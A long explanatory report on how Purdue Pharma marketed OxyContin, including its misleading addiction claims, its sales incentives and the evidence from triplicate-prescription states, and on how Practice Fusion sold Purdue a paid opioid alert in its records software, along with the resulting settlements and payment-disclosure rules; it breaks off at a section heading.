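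Before the 1990s, most American doctors reserved strong opioids for cancer and short-term pain because they feared that other patients would become addicted. Purdue wanted to sell OxyContin for back pain, arthritis and other lasting conditions, which are much more common than cancer. It therefore told doctors that addiction was rare among patients who took opioids for pain. The claim was wrong for long-term use. *Rates of Opioid Misuse, Abuse, and Addiction in Chronic Pain* (Vowles et al., 2015), a review of 38 studies, put the average rate of addiction among patients taking opioids for chronic pain at 8% to 12%.

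### The label and the promotional video

Purdue's sales representatives could show doctors OxyContin's official label, which the FDA approved in 1995. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) quotes the label's statement that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical trial had tested this for OxyContin, and the label did not identify who believed it. The label also described addiction as very rare when doctors used opioids properly for pain.

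Purdue had reason to doubt the first statement. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia who saw many patients addicted to the drug, reconstructed the campaign in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009). He reports that Purdue's own tests in 1995 showed that a person could extract 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet. Purdue still trained its representatives to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was less than one percent.

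In 2001 the FDA removed the statement about abuse from the label and replaced "very rare" with an acknowledgement that no data could establish how often chronic pain patients became addicted. By then OxyContin had been on sale for five years. Alpert and colleagues cite figures showing that prescriptions grew from 316,786 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001.

Purdue also sent doctors a video in which seven patients praised the drug. Alan Spanos, the pain specialist who recruited them, was a paid speaker for Purdue and said in the video that far fewer than 1% of pain patients became addicted. CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?* followed up on the seven patients 14 years later. Two had been abusing opioids when they died, and a third had become addicted but quit. Three said the drug had improved their lives, and one declined to answer questions. Seven patients are too few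 to show how common addiction is, but doctors who watched the video could not know how these patients would fare.

Federal investigators concluded that Purdue's videos minimised the drug's risks and made unsubstantiated claims, as Adams (2004) reported in a newspaper for doctors. The FDA had also sent Purdue two letters about misleading advertisements, some of which had appeared in the same newspaper.

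### Sales visits, bonuses and free supplies

Purdue spent about $200 million promoting OxyContin in 2001 alone. Van Zee, drawing partly on a 2003 report by congressional investigators, gives figures for the main parts of the campaign.

| What Purdue supplied | Scale |
|---|---|
| Sales representatives | 318 in 1996, 671 in 2000 |
| Sales bonuses | $71,500 on average in 2001, on top of an average salary of $55,000 |
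| Coupons for a free first supply | About 34,000 redeemed by 2001 |
| Pain conferences and speaker training | More than 40 events with more than 5,000 participants, 1996–2001 |
| Courses on pain that Purdue sponsored or funded | More than 20,000, 1996–2002 |

The average representative earned more from bonuses than from salary, and the highest bonus was nearly $240,000. Representatives therefore had a strong financial reason to increase sales and none to discourage unsuitable prescriptions. The coupons gave patients 7 to 30 days of free tablets, long enough for some of them to become physically dependent. Purdue held the conferences at resorts in Florida, Arizona and California and paid everyone's expenses. It recruited doctors, nurses and pharmacists there and trained them to speak to their colleagues about pain.

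Purdue used prescribing records to decide which doctors to visit. According to Alpert and colleagues, its early budgets directed representatives to the top 10% to 30% of doctors by past prescribing. Van Zee notes that the records identified doctors with many chronic pain patients, but also some who prescribed opioids carelessly. The Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* reports that between 2007 and 2017, Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose.

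Most of the growth in OxyContin prescriptions came from patients whose pain was not caused by cancer, the group Purdue wanted to reach. Their prescriptions rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, while those for cancer pain rose from about 250,000 to just over a million. By 2003, nearly half of the doctors prescribing OxyContin worked in primary care. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) worried that many of these primary care doctors had too little training in treating pain.

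Organisations that seemed independent of Purdue also told doctors that they were too afraid of opioids. Purdue gave money to the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine. In 1996 they issued a joint statement that, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*, supported opioids for chronic non-cancer pain, even as a first treatment. J. David Haddox, who chaired the committee that wrote the statement, was a paid speaker for Purdue and later joined the company. *Pills and the damage done* describes all-expenses-paid seminars where pain specialists and patient charities urged doctors to "overcome their opiophobia". It also mentions a 2007 American Medical Association course on pain that Purdue had funded.

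Many pain specialists sincerely believed that doctors were leaving patients in needless pain, and they were often right. Purdue could choose which of them to support, and its money gave those it chose a much larger audience. The funding does not prove that Purdue dictated what the groups it funded said.

### How a five-sentence letter became a landmark study

Purdue's marketing materials relied heavily on a letter of about 100 words that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, before OxyContin existed. Porter and Jick had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients and found that 11,882 had received at least one opioid. Of these, only four patients with no history of addiction had developed a well-documented addiction, or about one in 3,000. They concluded that addiction was rare among hospital patients with no such history.

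That conclusion may have been correct for those patients, but the letter did not report their doses, how long they took the drug or whether anyone followed them after they left hospital. It therefore could not show what would happen to a patient with back pain who took OxyContin at home for a year.

Later writers made the letter sound more substantial than it was. The journalist Sam Quinones, in *Dreamland* (2015), reports that *Scientific American* called it "an extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. To check, a reader would have had to find a bound volume of the journal in a library, since the full text was not yet online.

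*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017) found 608 citations of the letter by March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for other letters the journal published at about the same time. Two reviewers read how each citing article described the letter. Of these articles, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017) quotes one of the worst examples, a 1998 article claiming that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

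Repetition can make one piece of evidence look like many. Suppose a doctor thinks addiction is equally likely to be rare or common, and that one good study would double the odds that it is rare. After reading that study, the doctor should be about 67% confident that addiction is rare. If the doctor instead reads ten articles that all cite the study, and mistakes them for ten independent studies, the odds double ten times to 1,024 to 1, and the doctor becomes 99.9% confident. Weatherall and colleagues' simulated policymakers made a similar mistake when they counted some results twice.

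Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* criticises the misuse of the letter but itself miscounts the letter's sentences and reports two cases of addiction instead of four.

Citations of the letter rose considerably after OxyContin's launch, but the count does not show that Purdue caused the increase or how many doctors changed their prescribing because of the letter. Doctors had begun to cite it in the 1980s, and some would have continued without the company's help. Leung and colleagues concluded that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction, which is plausible but goes beyond what they measured. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, Jick came to regret how others had used the letter. The journal has since attached a warning to it, a step that Becker's editorial in the *BMJ* calls unprecedented.

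### States that required triplicate forms

Texas, California and New York have had much lower overdose death rates than their neighbours. The economist David Powell, one of Alpert's co-authors, calls this "sort of a mystery" in Marketplace's *A new piece of the opioid crisis origin story revealed*. Purdue's internal documents suggested an explanation.

When OxyContin launched, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the strongest opioids on a state form with three copies. The doctor kept one, the pharmacy kept another and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Many doctors disliked the paperwork and feared an investigation. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors had requested the forms, so the others could not prescribe OxyContin.

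Purdue held focus groups with doctors in 1995, before OxyContin's launch. Doctors in states with triplicate prescription forms said they would rarely or never use the drug. The research firm advised Purdue to promote OxyContin only in other states, because the few prescriptions it could expect in triplicate states would probably not justify a separate marketing effort.

Alpert and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the five triplicate states with the rest of the country before and after 1996. Before the launch, the triplicate states had somewhat higher overdose death rates, but the trends in the two groups were similar. In 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Overdose deaths also began to grow much faster in the other states.

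| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The expected rate is what these states would have had if their death rate had changed in line with that of the triplicate states. In 1996–2000, for example, they had 5.46 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Subtracting the 1.29 extra deaths leaves an expected rate of 4.17, and 1.29 is 31% of 4.17. Alpert and colleagues estimate that from 1996 to 2017, states without triplicate forms would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths, and 45% fewer from opioids, if they had required the forms when OxyContin was launched.

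Only five states had triplicate forms, so something else about them could have produced the difference. Four of the five are among the largest states, but the gap was even wider when the researchers compared these four with the four largest states without the forms, and it also appeared when they compared only big cities. Almost every triplicate state had slower growth in overdose deaths than its neighbours, so the gap does not come from a single unusual state. When the researchers assigned triplicate status to states at random, they rarely found an effect as large.

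The gap does not seem to be explained by triplicate states being better at preventing drug abuse in general. It remained when the researchers compared them with other states that monitored prescriptions in 1996, and when they adjusted for later opioid policies. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that mostly did not require the forms, were nearly identical in triplicate and non-triplicate states throughout the period. If doctors in the triplicate states had simply been more cautious about opioids, they should have prescribed less hydrocodone too.

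The effect of marketing is harder to separate from that of the forms themselves. Michigan and Indiana had also required triplicate forms, but both dropped them in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. Their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as fast as in states that had never required the forms, which suggests that the forms had not left doctors with lasting habits of caution. The five states that still required the forms at the launch had all dropped them by 2004, yet their deaths continued to grow more slowly. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause of the lasting gap, since Purdue kept visiting the doctors who already prescribed the most.

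This conclusion depends heavily on two states, which had required the forms for only six or seven years. The researchers also had no state-level figures for Purdue's marketing spending at the launch. They had its plans and payment records from 2013 to 2016, when Purdue's payments to doctors for OxyContin were 44% to 71% higher per person in the states without triplicate forms. The payment records fit the theory but come from nearly two decades after the launch.

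### Visits and payments in later years

Massachusetts has better records of sales visits because it sued Purdue in 2018 and forced the company to release details of more than 150,000 visits between 2007 and 2017. In *The Detailing Margin*, Staiger, Velasquez and colleagues (2026) linked each doctor's visits to Medicare claims. They compared doctors who received many visits with doctors who received few to see how each group's prescribing changed after the visits began.

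Patients of the heavily visited doctors filled 11% more prescriptions for Purdue's opioids, or about 0.76 more per doctor every three months. Most of the increase came from more patients taking the drugs rather than more intensive treatment of each patient. Three or four visits had about as much effect as eight or more. Representatives may have returned more often to doctors who were already responding, and the study could not separate that from the effect of the visits. The study also began more than a decade after OxyContin's launch, when doctors knew more about the drug's dangers, so it cannot show how well the first visits worked.

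The study also found that falls and fractures rose by 22% among patients of the heavily visited doctors, although signs of opioid misuse did not increase. Opioids can make people drowsy and unsteady, so the link is plausible. But injuries rose most among patients of doctors who received five to seven visits and did not clearly rise among patients of the most visited doctors, which makes it less certain that the visits caused the injuries. Staiger and colleagues suggest that the most visited doctors treated patients with a clearer need for opioids.

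Two studies by Hadland and colleagues cover the whole country and all companies that sold opioids for pain, but they measure payments instead of visits. The first, *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products to Physicians With Subsequent Opioid Prescribing* (2018), covered 369,139 doctors who prescribed opioids under Medicare. About 7% had received an opioid-related payment in 2014, usually a meal. These doctors prescribed 9.3% more opioids in 2015 than doctors who had received nothing, and each additional meal was associated with a further 0.7% increase.

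The second study, *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality From Opioid-Related Overdoses* (2019), compared 2,208 counties where doctors had received a total of $39.7 million in such payments. Counties with more payments per person had more deaths from prescription opioid overdoses a year later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of payments was associated with 18% more deaths, and the same increase in their value with 9% more. The number of payments seemed to matter more than their value, which fits the earlier evidence that a cheap lunch can influence prescribing.

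Both results are associations, and like other comparisons of paid and unpaid doctors, they may reflect which doctors companies choose to target. Companies target heavy prescribers, who may be more common in counties with more pain, injury and addiction. Measuring deaths a year after the payments does not solve this problem, because such differences between counties last for years. Payments also capture only part of a company's marketing. In Massachusetts, fewer than 40% of the doctors Purdue visited received a reportable payment from it in the same year.

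### How much marketing explains

Purdue argued in court that it could not have caused the opioid crisis because it made only 3.3% of the opioid pills that Americans bought between 2006 and 2012. That figure counts every pill equally, regardless of strength. Staiger and colleagues report that when the news organisations ProPublica and STAT adjusted for strength, they found that Purdue's share was 16%. Even that may understate Purdue's influence. In states without triplicate forms, Medicaid prescriptions for other oxycodone products also rose after 1996, perhaps because Purdue had made doctors more comfortable with strong opioids or because patients switched between similar drugs.

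Doctors were also under pressure to treat pain more seriously, and not all of that pressure came from drug companies. Pain specialists had argued since the 1980s that fear of addiction left patients suffering. In 1996 the American Pain Society campaigned for doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", alongside pulse and blood pressure. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to require pain assessments. Many states passed laws protecting doctors who prescribed high doses of opioids for long periods.

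These changes probably increased prescribing everywhere, but they don't easily explain why overdose deaths grew so much faster outside the five triplicate states. They were also partly connected to marketing. Purdue funded the American Pain Society and was one of only two drug companies that paid for the Joint Commission's courses on pain.

Regulators share the blame for letting misleading claims reach doctors. The FDA approved a label with an untested statement about abuse, and the official who led its review, Curtis Wright, later worked for Purdue. Purdue also misled the DEA about its efforts to keep opioids off the illegal market while asking for permission to manufacture more of them. Weak oversight helped the marketing succeed but does not excuse it. The triplicate forms suggest that stricter oversight could have limited both the marketing and its effects.

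Heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which no drug company promoted to doctors, caused most opioid deaths in later years. But some people began using them after taking prescription opioids. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and many people who had abused the old tablets switched to heroin. Heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and fentanyl deaths followed when dealers began mixing it with heroin.

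Alpert and colleagues include these deaths in their estimate. Some of them can reasonably be traced to the original marketing, but the new tablets and the illegal drug trade also contributed. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern United States, and California, Idaho and Texas are in the west and south, so its spread could exaggerate the gap after about 2013. But the effect remained in comparisons of states within the same region, and the 68% increase in 2001–2010 came before fentanyl became widespread.

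The best estimate is that OxyContin's launch and marketing together accounted for about a third of overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 in the states without triplicate forms. Marketing alone probably accounted for somewhat less, because the forms themselves discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug. But OxyContin was also sold and marketed in the triplicate states, so comparing other states with them may miss some of the harm. The remaining two-thirds of the deaths had other causes, including other companies' opioids, cocaine and other drugs, and whatever was already causing overdoses before 1996.

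### Guilty pleas and the 2026 settlement

A company affiliated with Purdue first pleaded guilty in 2007, admitting that some supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The penalties came to about $635 million. ProMarket's *OxyContin academic marketing the studies that fueled the opioid crisis* reports that federal investigators had recommended felony charges against three executives, but the Department of Justice let them plead guilty to misdemeanours. The department also sealed the evidence, so doctors did not learn how the company had misled them.

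Purdue continued its sales visits after the plea. In Massachusetts, they rose from between 500 and 1,000 a month in early 2007 to more than 2,000 a month at the peak in 2011. Annual OxyContin sales reached $3.1 billion in 2010, so a few months of sales could cover the penalties.

Purdue stopped sending representatives to promote opioids to doctors in February 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. In November 2020 it pleaded guilty to three federal felony conspiracies. One was to defraud the United States and violate drug laws, another was to pay kickbacks to doctors through its speaker programme, and the third was to pay kickbacks to an electronic health records company that showed doctors a treatment alert.

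The lawsuits took longer to settle because the Sacklers wanted protection from future claims. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier deal, five to four. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by the company's lawyers at Davis Polk, explains that the deal would have blocked claims against the family even by people who had not agreed to it. Under the new settlement, only those who accept payment give up their right to sue. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025.

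On April 28, 2026, a federal court sentenced Purdue to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit another $2 billion. The federal government will collect much less, because the fine became a claim in the bankruptcy and the Department of Justice agreed to credit money going to state, local and tribal governments against up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture, leaving $225 million of it to pay.

The $7.4 billion settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. The Sacklers will pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion of it over 15 years. Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, and most of the rest will pay for addiction treatment and prevention. Family members had received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went to taxes for the business (OPB, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, 2026). The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised Purdue on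 selling opioids, agreed to pay a separate $125 million (Wittenberg, *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*, 2026). In late October, a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's house in Connecticut, which is meant to help pay for the main settlement (Colliander, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, 2026).

Purdue no longer exists. Its opioid business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a company owned by a non-profit foundation that does not have to maximise profits. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026) explains that Knoa may sell opioids but not market them, and an independent monitor will check how it handles them. The Sacklers may never again sell opioids in the United States.

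The marketing ban makes permanent what Purdue began in 2018. Endo, another opioid maker, accepted similar restrictions. Its *Voluntary Opioid Operating Injunction* (2024) defines promotion broadly enough to cover any information meant to increase prescriptions, whether or not it is true. Such a ban avoids arguments over whether a representative misled a doctor, but it applies only to opioids and only to the companies that accepted it. Companies promoting other drugs can still pay bonuses for sales, visit the highest prescribers and train doctors as speakers.

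The settlement also requires Purdue and the Sacklers to publish more than 30 million documents about their opioid business. After the 2007 case, the most important evidence stayed sealed for a decade while the company continued to promote its opioids. The new documents may help researchers find out how Purdue divided its marketing between states when it launched OxyContin, which Alpert and colleagues could only infer.

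## Practice Fusion's paid treatment alert

One of Purdue's guilty pleas in 2020 concerned nearly $1 million it had paid Practice Fusion, a company whose software stores patients' medical records. In return, Practice Fusion added an alert that prompted doctors to assess patients' pain and listed strong opioids among the possible treatments. This is the clearest documented case of a company paying to shape the advice software gives.

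Most of the evidence comes from two court documents filed in January 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) contains only facts that Practice Fusion admitted. The formal charge, the department's *Information* (2020), repeats most of these facts and adds claims the company did not admit.

### Selling the alert to Purdue

Practice Fusion gave its software to doctors for free, and tens of thousands of clinicians used it during millions of patient visits a month. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Protecting the Integrity of EHR Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2020), doctors who took the software had to accept drug advertisements. Practice Fusion also charged drug companies for creating alerts within its clinical decision support.

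Practice Fusion and Purdue began talks in 2013. They first discussed a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether the patients had a history of substance abuse. The companies dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales. By early 2015, doctors were becoming wary of opioids and prescribing lower doses, and Purdue was considering ways to get them to assess pain at every visit.

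Practice Fusion offered to target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release drugs but also less profitable for Purdue. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. They put the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost.

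Practice Fusion admitted it knew that using such forecasts to sell an alert was unlawful. One employee told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them to Purdue in person. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting money from Purdue's commercial budget.

According to the charge, Purdue's own forecast was that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that the company would earn back about twice what it paid. A later version lowered the return to 1.31 times. Purdue expected eight times as many patients as Practice Fusion did but a much smaller return, so neither forecast is reliable evidence of what the alert achieved. Both companies did expect the alert to increase sales.

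Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, Purdue paid $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past patient records. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with "APPROPRIATELY" added in capitals.

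### What the doctor saw

The alert went live in July 2016. It had three parts, which appeared while the doctor was using a patient's record.

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. The second suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory. It appeared if the patient had at least two scores of four or more in the past three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain. The questions covered how bad the pain was at that moment, on average, and at its worst and least over the past day, and how it affected the patient's life.
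3. The third told the doctor to create a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

The first part therefore produced the scores that could trigger the other two. A patient who came in with a sore back in May and a sprained ankle in July, and rated the pain at four each time, could receive a pain treatment plan without having a lasting condition.

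To fill in the plan, the doctor chose from a drop-down menu of ten options in alphabetical order. The options included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. One was "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and long-acting or extended-release versions listed in brackets. The menu did not indicate which treatments to try first.

### Who designed it

Purdue's director of electronic marketing and the Practice Fusion employee in charge of the account reviewed drafts of the alert and suggested changes that would make opioid prescriptions more likely. In January 2016, for example, the marketing director proposed adding a box for doctors to tick when they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reassess the treatment later. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved adding these drugs as a treatment option, despite having no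 experience prescribing them or treating pain.

In April 2016 Purdue asked for a menu based on the treatments listed in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, "plus opioids". But the article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain, and it described the benefits of opioids for such pain as "much more questionable" than for short-term pain.

Prosecutors claimed that Purdue's marketers also helped choose the questionnaire, the guidelines and the rules for triggering the alert. According to the charge, a Purdue doctor listed concerns including "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy", but later approved the alert.

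People at both companies read the new opioid guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), published in March 2016, while designing the alert, but did not include the CDC's recommendations in it. The table compares the alert with these guidelines and other medical guidance.

| Source | Guidance | What the alert did |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with them |
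| CDC | Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release opioids to patients who had never taken any |
| Drug label | Reserve the drug for severe pain that other treatments cannot control | Offered it to patients with moderate pain, whatever they had tried |
| Journal article | Screen patients for addiction risk | Included no screening |
| Federal quality measure | Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or repeatedly scored four or more |

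### Why doctors had little chance of noticing

A doctor who meets a sales representative knows who employs them and can discount the advice. But the alert appeared inside software that doctors used for their ordinary work, drew on the patient's record and did not mention Purdue. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that Taitsman, VanLandingham and Grimm, who worked for the inspector general of the US health department, compared a biased tool to a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative.

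The alert also lacked the usual clue of a brand name. Purdue did not need one to benefit. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so if more doctors prescribed this type of drug, most of the branded sales would probably go to Purdue.

Nothing on the menu was false, and asking patients about pain is good medicine. A careful doctor could have noticed that the menu listed opioids like any other option, contrary to the CDC's advice. But the doctor would have needed the contract or the emails to tell whether a company had paid to influence the menu or it was just badly designed.

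### How many prescriptions the alert added

Practice Fusion presented early results at Purdue's headquarters in December 2016. In less than five months, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. Practice Fusion reported "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began, with the largest changes in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine.

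The same presentation showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share of any treatment compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat, so the figure does not show that the drugs worked less well than the alternatives. But it gave the companies no medical reason to encourage their use. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting said the alert had not received a proper legal review and considered pausing it. The companies kept it running, and the materials Practice Fusion sent for the review did not explain the alert's commercial purpose.

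The alert appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. The company admitted that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but the admitted facts do not give the size of the difference. Prosecutors also claimed that the alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company did not admit this claim and would have to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach.

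The comparison between clinicians has the same weakness as comparisons of doctors who do and don't accept meals. Doctors who treat many patients in pain would trigger more alerts, but they would also prescribe more opioids even if they ignored every alert. A Purdue document quoted in the charge mentions a test group and a control group, which could have provided better evidence. But prosecutors did not explain how the companies chose the groups or whether the groups had prescribed at similar rates before the alert.

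Even if the alerts led to 90,000 additional prescriptions, the upper end of the prosecutors' "tens of thousands", that would be only one for about every 2,600 alerts. But Purdue paid less than half a cent per alert, while the average sponsored meal in Carey, Lieber and Miller's study cost $16.

The two companies later presented a poster that seemed to show the opposite effect, with the share of care plans that included opioids falling from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alert led doctors to write many more care plans, and if the total rose by more than 64%, the number of plans with opioids would have risen too. According to the charge, the poster included no analysis of actual prescriptions and no mention that Purdue's marketing budget had paid for the alert.

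### The $145 million settlement

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The government agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and then drop the charges if the company kept to the terms.

The civil payment also covered matters unrelated to the pain alert, so the $145 million does not measure the harm the alert did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists the dates of fourteen paid arrangements for alerts between 2013 and 2017, including Purdue's, but does not name the other companies or their drugs. The table separates what Practice Fusion admitted from what the government only alleged.

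| Status | Main points |
|---|---|
| Admitted | Practice Fusion sought and accepted payment for an alert intended to increase opioid sales. Purdue's marketers helped design it, and it departed from medical guidance. |
| Charged but not admitted | The alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. |
| Alleged in the civil case | Practice Fusion made thirteen similar deals and let drug companies choose guidelines, set triggers and sometimes write the wording. It also obtained government certification for its software by misrepresenting what it could do. |

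The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* notes that nobody had determined whether the company was liable for the civil allegations. If they are true, Practice Fusion regularly gave advice that sponsors had paid for. Some of that advice might have been good for patients. Practice Fusion had promoted its services to Purdue with news stories about an alert that a vaccine manufacturer had paid for, and a reminder to vaccinate can be useful whoever funds it.

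The health technology company Allscripts bought Practice Fusion in February 2018. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes an Allscripts executive saying the conduct came before the purchase. The deal with Purdue did, but the alert stayed in the software for more than a year after the purchase.

### What the anti-kickback law covers

The main law in the case was the Anti-Kickback Statute, which dates from 1972. The part quoted in Prictor's *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (2022) makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully seek or accept anything of value in return for recommending, or arranging the purchase of, something that a federal health programme may pay for. The law also prohibits offering or making such a payment.

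Purdue paid Practice Fusion for the alert, which counted as a recommendation under the law. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, paid for some of the prescriptions. The emails about what to leave out of the proposal helped show that Practice Fusion knew what it was doing. The law does not require the advice to be false or to change what anyone buys, so the weak evidence that the alert led to additional prescriptions did not prevent a conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, the chairman of Purdue's board admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales and that the company knew the payment was unlawful.

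The same conditions exclude many other ways to influence software. The law would not apply to a program that takes money to recommend mortgages or hotels, because no federal health programme pays for them. It may not apply if a drug company influences a program without paying its owner, for example by publishing material that the program uses. Without emails like Practice Fusion's, prosecutors could also struggle to show that a company knowingly sold its recommendations.

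Advertising is harder to classify. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that paying to influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", whereas a marketing programme that displayed a banner did not. The warning was one employee's opinion, not a court ruling, but it shows that the company saw an advantage in selling open advertisements.

Prosecutors also have to find out about a payment before they can act. Prictor notes that it is unclear how this payment came to light, but that whistleblowers started at least two of four major US fraud cases against medical software companies. A whistleblower in the US can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Australia offers no such reward, and Prictor argues that a similar payment would be harder to uncover there.

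*Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* found that six health record companies had reached settlements totaling $379.8 million, but only one case involved influencing what doctors prescribed. Deals to influence prescribing may be rare, or they may seldom be discovered.

### Asking software companies for a written assurance

Taitsman, VanLandingham and Grimm (2020), in *Commercial Influences on Electronic Health Records*, described how commercial influence can corrupt the decision tools in medical records software. They noted that software companies could add such tools without prior approval or routine checks afterwards. Because buyers could not be expected to inspect the code, the three officials proposed that buyers ask for a formal attestation that the tools were free of commercial bias and followed sound clinical standards.

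An attestation takes little effort and could make a later lie easier to punish, because the company could no longer say that nobody had asked. But it would not have exposed the pain alert if Practice Fusion had been willing to lie on it. The company had already signed a contract promising to follow national guidelines, and it repeatedly told investigators that it had found nothing troubling. Attestations would probably work better if buyers could also see who had paid for each alert. Prictor suggests that the Australian drug industry's trade body should publish payments to software companies, as it already does with payments to healthcare providers.

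The 2020 agreement imposed a stricter check on Practice Fusion itself, requiring an independent organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before doctors could see it. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about the scheme, and it removed all the alerts that drug companies had paid for.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company agreed in March 2022 to pay another $200,000 and accept an eleven-week extension to settle a dispute over whether it had complied, though it denied any breach. Steven Mack, its director of national accounts in 2015 and 2016, pleaded guilty to attempting to obstruct the investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*). In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, community service and a $20,000 fine (HHS Office of Inspector General,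 *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine*, 2024).

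## Public disclosure of payments

The main US response to the influence of industry payments has been to publish them. Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. The act requires companies to report their payments, and anyone can look them up in the Open Payments database. It does not limit what companies may give or what doctors may accept.

Disclosure could reduce the influence of payments in three ways. Patients could look up their doctors and avoid those whose ties to drug companies worry them. Doctors could turn down payments because they would be embarrassed to see them published. Researchers and prosecutors could use the records to find payments that distort care.

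### What companies must report

The law applies to drug and medical device makers and to group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for hospitals. They have had to record their payments since August 2013, and CMS published the first data in September 2014. The law at first covered payments to physicians and teaching hospitals, and since 2021 the database has also included payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and several other groups.

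According to CMS's *Data Collection*, companies must report any single payment above $13.82 in 2026, and smaller ones if the recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13. An average sponsored lunch is just large enough to be reported. Companies submit each year's data by the end of the following March, doctors have 45 days to dispute entries about themselves, and CMS publishes the results by June 30.

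The $14.67 billion total for 2025 comes from 17.07 million records, according to CMS. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) reports that the recipients included 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals in addition to the physicians.

### Few patients look

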